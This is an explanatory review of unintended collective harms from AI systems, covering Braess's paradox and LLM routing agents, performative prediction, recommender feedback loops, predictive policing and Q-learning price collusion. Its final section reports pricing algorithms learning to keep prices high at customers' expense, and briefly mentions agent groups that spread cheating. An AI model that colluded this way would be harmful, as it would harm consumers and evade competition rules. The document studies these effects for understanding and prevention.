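# Detecting and Preventing Unintended Negative Consequences of AI in Complex Human-Machine Interactions

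## What an unintended collective harm is

An unintended collective harm is a bad result that many people, companies or machines produce together although none of them intends it. Traffic jams are a common example, and stock-market crashes are a rarer one. Economists and sociologists studied such results long before artificial intelligence (AI), but software now contributes to them. Navigation apps choose routes for millions of drivers, trading programs buy from and sell to one another, and bots post and edit on large websites. In *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on systems that combine people and machines, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) point out that even simple, unintelligent programs can produce undesirable outcomes when they are numerous and depend on one another.

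### Unintended, unforeseen and perverse

An unintended consequence of a purposeful action is an effect the actor did not aim for, even if the actor foresaw it. *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (Andrews, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that also causes drowsiness. The doctor does not want the drowsiness but expects it, and so tells the patient not to drive. An unforeseen consequence is one the actor did not expect.

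Many writers treat "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, a habit that goes back to the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. His 1936 essay "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" attempted a systematic analysis of why deliberate acts have results that people don't expect. Merton listed five causes. The first is ignorance, since nobody can know everything that bears on a decision. The second is error, such as repeating a habit that worked under older conditions. Third, an immediate interest can be so pressing that people disregard later effects. Fourth, a basic value can require an act regardless of its results. Fifth, a prediction can change people's behavior so that it doesn't come true. For example, if a radio station forecasts a jam on a bridge and drivers stay away, the jam never forms.

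All of this concerns failures of foresight, or at least of attention, and in later work Merton himself used "unintended" to mean "unanticipated". That usage obscures an important class of harms, those that people foresee but don't intend. China's government introduced the one-child policy to slow population growth, and a shortage of girls followed because many families preferred sons. According to Susan Greenhalgh's history of the policy, *Just One Child* (2008), officials had anticipated the shortage but went ahead anyway and kept the subject out of public debate. Anyone who takes "unintended" to mean "unforeseen" will be too quick to excuse those officials, or a company that deploys an AI system knowing what harm is likely to follow.

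A perverse outcome is a kind of unintended consequence that works against the action's aim. If an irrigation scheme meant to raise harvests also spreads a waterborne disease, the disease is an unintended drawback, but harvests may still rise. If the scheme slowly fills the soil with salt until harvests fall below their old level, the outcome is perverse. Some unintended consequences are welcome, as when aspirin taken for pain also helps prevent heart attacks.

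### Agents and the whole they form

Merton's cases usually involve one actor, such as a government, and one action, so describing collective harms requires a few more terms. An agent is a person, company or AI system that chooses actions and responds to what follows from them. People and AI systems whose choices affect one another together form a human-machine system. Tsvetkova and colleagues give several reasons for studying people and machines as one system. Machines behave differently from people, and people behave differently towards machines than towards each other. Sometimes people change what they do merely because they suspect a machine is present. People's reactions to one version of an AI system can also influence the next version by becoming its training data.

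A collective outcome is a property of the whole population that no single agent chooses, such as total travel time or market concentration. It is not always bad. Companies build trading algorithms for their own profit, yet the review finds that these algorithms can correct wrong prices and make markets work better. Collective outcomes are awkward because they can differ in kind from a sum or average of individual behaviour.

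Agents often reach such outcomes through a local learning rule, by which each agent changes its behaviour using only its own experience, without regard to the whole. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) describes a simulation in which 40 agents run by a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) commuted for 20 days, choosing between two routes based on the travel times they remembered. On the first day, all of them took the route that is faster when empty. Within about six days, they had settled into a split of 15 on one route and 25 on the other, and none of them switched routes after that. This split made the travel times equal, although no agent had set out to equalise them.

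The agents had reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent would do better by changing its own behaviour alone. *Braess's Paradox* (Third Bit, 2026) points out that such a state need not be the best one for the group as a whole. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) describes two standards that traffic researchers use. Under user-optimisation, each traveller picks their own quickest route. Under system-optimisation, a central controller assigns routes to minimise total travel time. The two can produce different results because of externalities, which are the good or bad effects of an agent's choice on others that the agent does not take into account.

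### The Braess network

In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that drivers who each choose their own fastest route can all end up with longer trips than if they had coordinated. In a well-known version of his network, 4,000 drivers want to travel from Start to End, through either town A or town B. Each route has a narrow road, which takes (number of cars)/100 minutes, and a wide road, which takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The narrow road comes first on the A route, from Start to A, and last on the B route, from B to End.

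With only these routes, the drivers split evenly, 2,000 on each, and every trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. This is an equilibrium because a driver who switched routes would be the 2,001st car on the other narrow road and would take 65.01 minutes.

Now the authorities open a link from A to B so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can use both narrow roads and skip both wide ones. The first driver to try this needs about 40 minutes and saves 25. Others follow because they notice the faster route or their navigation apps show it. If x drivers use the link and the rest stay evenly divided between the old routes, each narrow road carries 2,000 + x/2 cars. The trip by the link then takes 40 + x/100 minutes, and the trip by either old route takes 65 + x/200.

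| Drivers using the link | Minutes by the link | Minutes by either old route | Average over all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first to try it) | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

The link is always quicker than the old routes, so drivers keep switching to it. At first the average travel time falls slightly. Once 2,500 drivers use the link, their trip takes 65 minutes, the same as before it opened, while trips on the old routes take much longer than before. Drivers stop switching only when all 4,000 use the link, and everyone's trip then takes 4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes.

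Nobody goes back to an old route because it would make their own trip longer. HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from Heidelberg University, shows this with one driver who tries it. This driver still shares the narrow road to A with everybody else, which takes 40 minutes, and then takes the wide road for 45. The total is 85 minutes, five more than before. Going through B also takes 85 minutes, with the wide road first. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with every driver on it, and a wide road always takes 45, so a driver always saves time by swapping a wide road for a narrow one, whatever the others do.

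Each extra car on a narrow road delays every other car there by a hundredth of a minute, which no driver would notice. Across almost 4,000 cars, this externality adds up to about 40 minutes. A driver who gives up the link loses 5 minutes and saves the others about 40 in total, but has no personal reason to do it.

The authorities opened the link to shorten journeys, but it made them longer. Each driver's switch, however, did what that driver wanted at the time. Merton's causes don't fit the drivers well. Even if every driver had the table above, which would remove all ignorance and error, the link would still be the better choice for each of them. Immediate interest comes closest, but a driver who ignored it would not benefit later either.

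The link does harm in this network only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. With 2,000 drivers instead of 4,000, it would cut everyone's trip from 55 minutes to 40. In Braess's own example, Nagurney and Nagurney calculate that the new road raises the travel cost for six units of traffic from 83 to 92. The traffic ends up spread evenly over the three available routes, so the harm does not require everyone to use the new road. It occurs only while demand lies between 2.58 and 8.89 units. Below that range the new road helps, and above it nobody uses the road.

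Artificial learners can reach the same equilibrium as the imagined drivers. *D3C* (2020) put agents on a Braess network and let each one adjust its route by gradient descent, making repeated small changes that reduced its own travel time. They settled at the equilibrium, where travel times were 80/65 of the best attainable. Language models behave less uniformly. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) had 18 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o play a version in which opening the link raises the equilibrium cost from 300 to 360. How many agents took the link depended heavily on how the experimenters presented the history of play. When agents received a short summary of their own past choices and how much worse each had been than the best route, an average of 17.7 of the 18 took the link over 40 rounds. When they received a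 full transcript with everyone's choices and the raw payoffs, the average was 4.7. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, it was 14.8.

Agents with full transcripts mostly switched back and forth more and responded less well to their own results, so the 4.7 should not be read as cooperation. In the network with the link, agents with summaries generally played better by the usual standard but earned less. GPT-4o is an old model by now and newer ones may play differently, but a model that is better at reducing its own travel time should, if anything, find the link sooner.

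### Harm without a faulty part

If a navigation app shows a closed bridge as open and sends drivers to a dead end, repairing the app removes the harm. In the Braess network, even flawless apps with perfect live data would correctly send their drivers over the link, and everyone would still need 80 minutes. A workable test for telling the two kinds of harm apart is whether the harm remains when a perfect part replaces the suspect one. Checking AI systems one at a time would miss the second kind, because every app in the Braess network would pass.

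One might object that the app's design is at fault, because an app should account for the delay it causes to others. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) takes roughly this view, arguing that good route recommenders must account for the collective effects they trigger. This seems right to me as a demand on the designers of the whole system, but calling an app's failure to meet it a "fault" stretches the word.

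It is reasonable to ask this of whoever designs the whole system, but harder to ask it of a single company. If a small app maker steered its hundred customers back to the old routes, their trips would take more than 84 minutes instead of 80. A maker with 2,000 customers could cut their trips to 75 minutes by dividing them between the old routes, but its rivals' customers would then need only 60, giving its own customers good reason to switch apps.

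Real navigation services show at least the first half of this pattern. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) used GPS data to simulate traffic in three cities, with route recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom and two other services. As more drivers followed the recommendations, the recommended routes concentrated on fewer roads, in every city and for every service. In light traffic, the services still lowered carbon dioxide emissions. Concentration is an unintended collective outcome, and whether it does harm depends on how full the roads are.

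The full paradox is well known, but the evidence for it on real roads is fairly thin. Stuttgart built a new street to ease traffic in its centre, but congestion got worse until the city closed the street again. Traffic also flowed better when New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and when Seoul closed a main tunnel for maintenance in 1999. Third Bit cites such cases as proof that the paradox is not merely theoretical. Nagurney and Nagurney are more cautious, because many of the reports come from the popular press and because it is hard to control demand or measure travel times accurately on real roads. Traffic may have improved during the closures because some drivers stayed at home.

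The example leaves three questions open. The first is whether anyone can predict such a result. For 4,000 identical drivers and four roads, arithmetic is enough. For a real network, *D3C* says it is difficult to know when the paradox may arise. This is because, as Kelly explains in *The Mathematics of Traffic in Networks*, drivers choose routes by the delays they expect, and those delays depend on the routes that others choose.

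Another question is whether anyone can recognise the harm when it happens. In the Braess network, the average trip doesn't exceed the original 65 minutes until more than 1,000 drivers use the link. Once all drivers use it, none of them can observe the 65-minute trip that was possible before the link opened.

The last question is whether anybody can prevent the harm. Closing the link would work here, and in theory a toll would too. But somebody has to act in time, and Andrews finds that courts, legislatures and regulators mostly respond only after there is evidence of harm.

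## Feedback loops between people and the systems trained on their behaviour

Unlike the roads in the Braess network, many AI systems change in response to people's behaviour, because their makers keep retraining them on records of it. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the behaviour that later supplies its inputs or training data. As the loop repeats, a small effect can die away or grow until it dominates everything else. Which happens depends largely on how strongly people respond, and in simple cases a short calculation gives the answer.

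### Once round the loop

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) defines coevolution as a process in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. Its main example is the recommender system, software that suggests products, songs, posts or routes based on what users have chosen before.

For example, a customer buys coffee from an online shop, which stores the purchase along with millions of others. At the end of the month, the shop retrains its recommender on the enlarged dataset, and the new version ranks coffee slightly higher for customers with similar histories. More of them now see coffee, and some who would otherwise have bought tea or nothing buy it. Their purchases go into the next month's training data, where they look just like unprompted purchases.

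The feedback loop is hard to study from outside the platforms. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that the available data usually show what users chose but not what the platform had recommended. Researchers also don't know how often platforms retrain their models.

Recommendations are much older than computers. Librarians and television advertisements influenced people's choices, and changes in those choices influenced later advice. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, AI has magnified five features of this feedback loop. Recommenders are present on every kind of online platform, persuade well because they are personal, and leave a detailed trace of suggestions and responses. Companies can retrain them quickly with little human oversight, and the number of users and products makes the system very complex.

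### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A forecast can change the thing it forecasts. If a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Standard machine learning assumes there is no such effect, which is true for weather forecasts but not for lending. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions that have this effect performative and analyse mathematically what happens when someone keeps retraining the model that makes them.

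Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when the model with parameters θ is in use. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ affects both the forecasts and the data, which makes the risk hard to minimise directly. Retraining avoids this difficulty by treating the latest data as fixed. It picks the parameters θₜ₊₁ with the smallest average error on data from D(θₜ), the distribution under the previous model. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

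Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so a high γ means the data firmly determine the best model. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Retraining any two models, each on the data it produces, leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. If any of the conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases.

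Suppose, for example, that 10 of every 100 borrowers would default if the bank added nothing to its interest rates for risk, and that each additional default it forecasts per 100 borrowers causes e more actual defaults. If the bank forecasts θ defaults per 100 borrowers, the average number of actual defaults is 10 + eθ. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the average of the latest data, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + eθ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so their ratio is 1. The sensitivity is e, so for positive e the theorem's condition is e < 1.

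| Round | Forecast, e = 0.5 | Defaults | Forecast, e = 1.2 | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 19.7 | 74.4 | 99.3 |

With e = 0.5, the forecasts approach 20, the solution of θ = 10 + 0.5θ. At that point the bank forecasts 20 defaults and gets 20, so the forecast is unbiased and retraining no longer changes it. An auditor who checked only the model's accuracy would approve it, even though the number of defaults has doubled.

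With e = 1.2, defaults keep rising until, by the sixth round, every borrower defaults. The forecast's absolute error is a warning sign, as it grows from 12 points in the first round to 25 in the fifth, but as a share of actual defaults the error falls from 55% to 25%. If the bank instead runs the common check of testing each new model on held-out cases from its training data, it will find no bias in any round. A system's own accuracy score can thus look good, or even perfect, while the harm grows. To see the harm, the bank would have to know that only 10 borrowers would default without the mark-up, and it can't learn this from data collected after it starts using the model.

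A stable loop can also take a long time to settle. With e = 0.5, the forecast comes within one point of its final level after four retrainings. With e = 0.8, the final level is 50 and the forecast takes 17 retrainings to get that close. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes the general pattern that convergence slows as the ratio εβ/γ approaches 1. In noisy data, the early rounds of a loop just below the threshold would look much like those of a loop just above it.

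Some forecasts make the outcome they predict less likely, as when the announcement of a traffic jam keeps drivers away from a bridge. For these forecasts, e in the formula is negative. With e = −0.5, the forecast swings above and below 6.7 before settling there. With e = −1, each retraining replaces the last error with the opposite one, so the forecast alternates between 10 and 0 forever.

Searching for the performatively optimal model instead of the stable one is not a sure remedy, because it can favour models that make people more predictable, and performative risk does not measure whether that is good for them. Perdomo and colleagues show why the two models can differ with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. Suppose that chance is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by a quarter of a percentage point for every point added to the forecast. Retraining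 settles at a forecast of 76.7%, which matches the coin's actual chance of heads. A forecast of 90% has the lowest average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that when sensitivity is low, every stable model lies close to every optimal one.

Their theory assumes that the data depend only on the currently deployed model, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. This doesn't quite hold for people, who have habits and memories. Later work has relaxed other parts of the theory. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) covers several learners that retrain simultaneously and influence one another. If each joint retraining shrinks the distance to equilibrium by a factor α, and errors in retraining never exceed a bound η, the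 learners end up within η/(1 − α) of the equilibrium. Errors of at most 1 can thus add up to 2 when α is 0.5, and to 10 when α is 0.9. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that choosing at random among past models leads to stability without any assumption about how the data respond. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reports a proof that retraining a generative model partly on its own output converges if the generated share of the training data is small enough.

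All these results concern only whether a loop settles. Judging whether it settles in a good state requires studying particular systems.

### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether recommenders narrow what each person chooses, make everyone choose the same things, or both. Some have found that recommenders broaden each person's consumption while concentrating total demand on a few popular items, a pattern known as the diversity paradox. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) examined this pattern in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, using simulations that start from real records of purchases and music listening.

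The shopping data come from Amazon customers in the United States who volunteered their purchase histories, and the music data come from users of the website Last.fm. Removing people who were not regularly active left 1,021 shoppers with 1,448 items and 366 listeners with 9,254 artists. The researchers trained eight recommender algorithms on the first months of data and then simulated two years of choices. On each simulated day, users picked as many items as they had on the corresponding day in the real data.

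The adoption rate, which the researchers set to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, is the probability that a user takes an item from the recommender's list of 20. Otherwise, the user chooses alone from a set of generally popular items (40%), personal favourites (40%) and items new to that user (20%). These choices follow a softmax rule, in which the probability of picking an item is proportional to exp(V/τ). V is the item's value to the user, which depends partly on its popularity and partly on chance. A low τ makes the user pick the most valued item nearly every time, and a high τ makes the choice almost random. At the end of each of 24 simulated months, the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices made so far.

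The Gini coefficient measures concentration. It is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items take nearly all sales. With the SpectralCF algorithm on the Amazon data, the coefficient for total demand at the end of the run was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. In one comparison of selected products, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced sales of every other product shown, by up to 86%. On the Amazon data, most of the other algorithms also concentrated demand, though less strongly. The changes were mild on the music data.

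SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 had the sharpest increases in concentration on the Amazon data, and they also more than doubled the overlap between different users' purchases. A likely reason is that they recommend few distinct items. In accuracy tests before the simulation, SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7% of the catalogue, or about 25 items. DCN-V2 covered 4% and BPR 7%, while each of the other five algorithms covered at least 39%. If a shop shows nearly the same 25 items to everyone and everyone follows its advice, demand will become concentrated even if the shop never retrains its recommender. Comparing adoption rates therefore doesn't show how much of the rise from 0.71 to 0.95 comes from the feedback loop. Measuring that would require a comparison with a recommender that was trained once and never retrained.

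The results for individual diversity depend on the comparison. At the end of the two years, users with high adoption rates generally spread their consumption more evenly than users with low ones, especially in the music data. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), by the same group a few months earlier, used this kind of comparison to conclude that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. But when the group later followed each adoption rate over time, individual diversity fell month after month at every rate.

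Both observations can be true. As an invented example, suppose the average individual Gini coefficient rises over two years from 0.40 to 0.50 without recommendations, and from 0.30 to 0.40 with full adoption. At the end, people who follow recommendations have more varied consumption than those who don't (0.40 against 0.50), but consumption has become less varied in both groups.

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what individuals consume. I think their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on concentration. They report the decline at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where no one takes a recommendation and the recommender cannot be the cause. A simpler explanation is that the simulated users narrow their own choices, since personal favourites make up 40% of what they choose from and popular items gain value. The measure is also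 weak because it shows how evenly people spread their consumption over the items they chose, not how many different items they chose. A person who only ever buys coffee gets a score of 0, which means perfectly even consumption.

The results also call for caution because a few hundred listeners from 2006 to 2008 are a small basis for claims about streaming services today, and a formula made all the choices. Experiments on real platforms could test the results, but outsiders can rarely run them. The simulations do show that algorithms trained on the same purchases can have very different collective effects, and the algorithms' accuracy is a poor guide to these effects. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a theoretical study in which a recommender with perfect accuracy made users' interests degenerate quickly, while some randomness in the choices and a larger pool of items slowed the process.

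### Police patrols and crime records

A feedback loop can be much more harmful when it affects where the police go. PredPol, an American company, sold software that predicts crime in the way seismologists predict aftershocks. Each recorded crime raises the expected crime rate in its area, and the effect fades over time. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an explanation of why this method works better for earthquakes. Seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens, whereas the police discover many offences only where they patrol.

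In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. In their simulation, it kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated rates of drug use. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) then used a very small model to explain why. That model predates the general theory of performative prediction, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists it as a special case of the theory.

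The model is an urn containing red balls for the crimes on record in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day, the police draw a ball, put it back and send their only officer to the area it represents. They add another ball of the same colour only if the officer discovers a crime there.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. The patrols still don't even out. The long-run share of patrols in area A is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If chance leads to a split of 90 to 10, the officer will find nine times as many crimes in the more heavily patrolled area, and the new records will seem to justify the split.

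The result is more extreme when the rates are unequal. Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. If patrols should be proportional to crime, B should get 52.4% of them. Instead, B's share is certain to approach 100%, because the model counts the difference in crime twice. Each visit to B is more likely to turn up a crime, and B also gets more visits.

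The proof establishes the long-run outcome but not how long it takes to arrive. Suppose the police allocate each year's patrols using only the previous year's records. Starting from an even split, B's share of patrols is 52.4% after one year, which happens to be the correct share, and 54.8% after two. It reaches 62% after five years and passes 90% after 24. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a factor of 1.1 each year, much as the bank's error grows by a factor of 1.2 in the runaway case. If the police never discard old records, the drift is even slower. When areas have similar crime rates, a runaway bias can therefore take decades to build up.

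Ensign and colleagues took the two areas of Oakland with the most drug crime on record and estimated that they had 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day. On those figures, the busier area should get 56.7% of the patrols. In simulations of 1,000 days, in which old records were gradually dropped, the busier area ended up with all the patrols. To correct this, they proposed discarding some of the discovered crimes before updating the model. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area, the police should discard 90% of the crimes discovered there and only 10% of those discovered in the other area. With this change, the simulated patrols moved towards the right proportions.

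The main objection, made by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, is that most predictive policing systems learn from burglaries, robberies and similar crimes rather than from arrests. The public mostly reports these crimes, and victims can call the police regardless of where officers are patrolling. According to figures in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80% of all reported crimes, and police at the scene report about 6%.

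Ensign and colleagues found that reported crimes weaken the loop without removing it. Under their equation, the busier Oakland area gets 59.9% of the patrols instead of 56.7% if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, and about 57.1% if police discoveries make up only 6% of the records. The second increase is too small to call a runaway loop, which strongly supports the objection, at least for burglary. The objection is much less convincing for drug offences, which seldom have a victim who calls the police. Ensign and colleagues also found that PredPol's own algorithm, which is more complicated than an urn model, still seemed prone to the problem in simulations with many reported crimes.

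The calculation also assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere. A simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and co-authors showed that a system trained only on victims' reports predicts too few hotspots in districts where people report a smaller share of crimes. This error comes from the data rather than a feedback loop, so it will persist but need not grow over time.

Brantingham and colleagues also looked at arrests from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Each day, officers in three police divisions received a map with 20 small target areas, chosen by either the algorithm or a human analyst. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests and crime inside the target areas both roughly doubled on algorithm days, and arrests per crime were no higher.

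The trial is useful evidence about the immediate effects of replacing an analyst with an algorithm, but poor evidence about feedback. The algorithm and the analyst worked on different, randomly chosen days in the same divisions, so both could draw on crime records that patrols of either kind had influenced. Any bias that built up through those records would have affected both and largely cancelled out in the comparison. The paper says that the trial cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with, and that there may be cause for pessimism if a system uses arrests or discretionary offences instead. The AI Incident Database's copy of an investigation by The Markup attributes the study to PredPol's founders, which is a conflict of interest. Independent studies are scarce because the companies did not publish their raw data (The Markup, 2021).

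*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) uses records from a large American city where the police chose target areas for patrols with PredPol software. In November 2019, the city added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes that determined these areas. The software also kept calculating target areas from the original set of crimes, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare places that the police were told to patrol with similar places that they were not.

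Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 target areas. Recorded traffic incidents appeared to rise, though the evidence was weaker. The patrols also increased the racial disparity in arrests for traffic incidents and serious violent crime, to the disadvantage of Black people. In the bank example's terms, e is negative for serious crime because patrols prevent some of the crimes that would have attracted further patrols. For traffic offences, e is probably positive because officers find more offences when they are present. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the police feed into the system. The urn model omits this because it treats crime rates as fixed.

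Real crime patterns also shift over time. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used actual crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. They compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where crime has been dense. They ran each method under eight conditions, with 40 or 400 officers, one type of crime or all types, and with or without reports from the public.

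PredPol's method was on average fairer and more accurate than the maps in most conditions. But inequality between neighbourhoods in their share of patrols grew in all eight conditions with PredPol, compared with six for maps based on the past month and three for maps based on a longer history. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes they mostly shifted towards White ones, contrary to what critics expect. The racial bias sometimes shrank for a while when new crimes drew officers elsewhere, whereas in the urn model it grows steadily.

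These results weaken the claim that predictive software is worse than what it replaces, since a plain map of past crimes can create a feedback loop too. They don't show that the software is safe over longer periods, because a method that starts out fairer but loses fairness faster may eventually become the less fair one. The simulation also assumes that official records contain every crime and that patrols don't deter anyone. Jabri's findings suggest that patrols do deter some serious crime, so the simulation probably overstates the feedback loop for those crimes.

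## Harms that arise among interacting AI agents

Recommenders and crime-prediction systems adapt to people. AI agents can also adapt to one another, so each agent's behaviour affects what the others learn. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers still mostly test AI systems in isolation. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that analysing single agents or their surroundings separately cannot fully explain what groups of agents do. In experiments, groups of AI agents have raised prices, settled on biased conventions and spread cheating, although the same agents showed little or no sign of this on their own.

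### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Competition authorities can prosecute a cartel for agreeing to raise prices, but algorithmic collusion needs no agreement. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) uses the term for independent pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive level, and dates the idea to around 2015. The best-known demonstration, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error.

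Their simulated market has two sellers with similar products, which cost 1 per unit to supply. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, then out of every 100 potential customers the first seller gets

q₁ = 100 · exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. A seller's profit is its sales times the difference between price and cost.

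| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| 1.54 | 1.54 | 25.0 |
| 1.78 | 1.78 | 32.3 |
| 1.62 | 1.78 | 35.5 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 1.92 | 33.7 |

The competitive price of 1.47 is the equilibrium when the sellers compete for a single period. Both would earn more at 1.78, but at that price each has an incentive to undercut the other.

Q-learning is a local learning rule, since each seller learns only from the profits it earns itself. The seller keeps a table of estimates. Its rows are the situations the seller may face, here the two prices charged in the period before. With 15 allowed prices there are 225 situations, and the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. Each cell estimates the total profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation and choosing the best-rated prices from then on, with each later period counting 5%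 less than the one before. At first the seller picks prices at random. Over time it makes fewer random choices and more often picks the price with the highest estimate. After each period it corrects one cell:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × highest estimate in the new situation).

In an invented example, both sellers have been charging 1.78. Staying there forever is worth 32.3/(1 − 0.95) = 646. One seller's table lists a cut to 1.62 at 650, so the seller tries it and earns 35.5. The rival responds by dropping its price to 1.54, and the highest value in the first seller's table for this new situation is only 620. The value of the cut falls to 0.85 × 650 + 0.15 × (35.5 + 0.95 × 620) = 646.2. After a second try with the same result, it falls to 642.9, which is below the value of staying at 1.78. If the rival had not responded, the cut would have been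 worth 35.5 + 0.95 × 646 = 649.2, and the seller would have kept undercutting.

The rival's reaction comes from its own table, which it filled in the same way. Neither program contains an instruction to punish price cuts or to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Across all the learning settings they tried, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In their main setting, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

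The sellers profit at their customers' expense, unlike the drivers in the Braess network, who harm themselves. The sellers therefore have no reason to look for a fault. Antitrust policy offers little help because it typically targets explicit agreements. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) uses market manipulation by AI agents as an example of behaviour that is deviant but not explicitly illegal.

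### Slow learning as an alternative explanation

Sellers may keep prices high because they have not yet discovered that undercutting is profitable, so high prices alone do not prove that they have learned to punish price cuts. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak simulated Q-learning firms that chose how much to produce. The firms kept output low even when they had no memory and cared only about the present. Such firms cannot punish rivals, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that they had failed to learn the best strategy.

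To rule out the possibility that the sellers had merely overlooked the benefits of undercutting, the researchers made them care less about the future. When the weight on the next period fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%, and much of that 16% may come from the coarse list of allowed prices. Removing the sellers' memory had a similar effect. The researchers also waited until both strategies had settled and then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller cut its price to about 1.54, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut cost the seller more than it earned. A rival that had overlooked the benefits of undercutting would have no reason to react this way.

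Other algorithms can give different results. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain that algorithms exploring prices at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. They are responding to work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose algorithms explore prices mechanically. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research in which prices became competitive or stayed high depending on whether the algorithm learned from the profits it would have made at other prices.

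The broadest comparison so far supports the sceptics on most algorithms. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning methods in a market where the cheaper seller takes all customers. One method, UCB, kept prices near the ceiling when it played against itself. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices within ten million periods. The Q-learning result therefore holds for Q-learning in certain markets, but it is weak evidence about learning algorithms in general.

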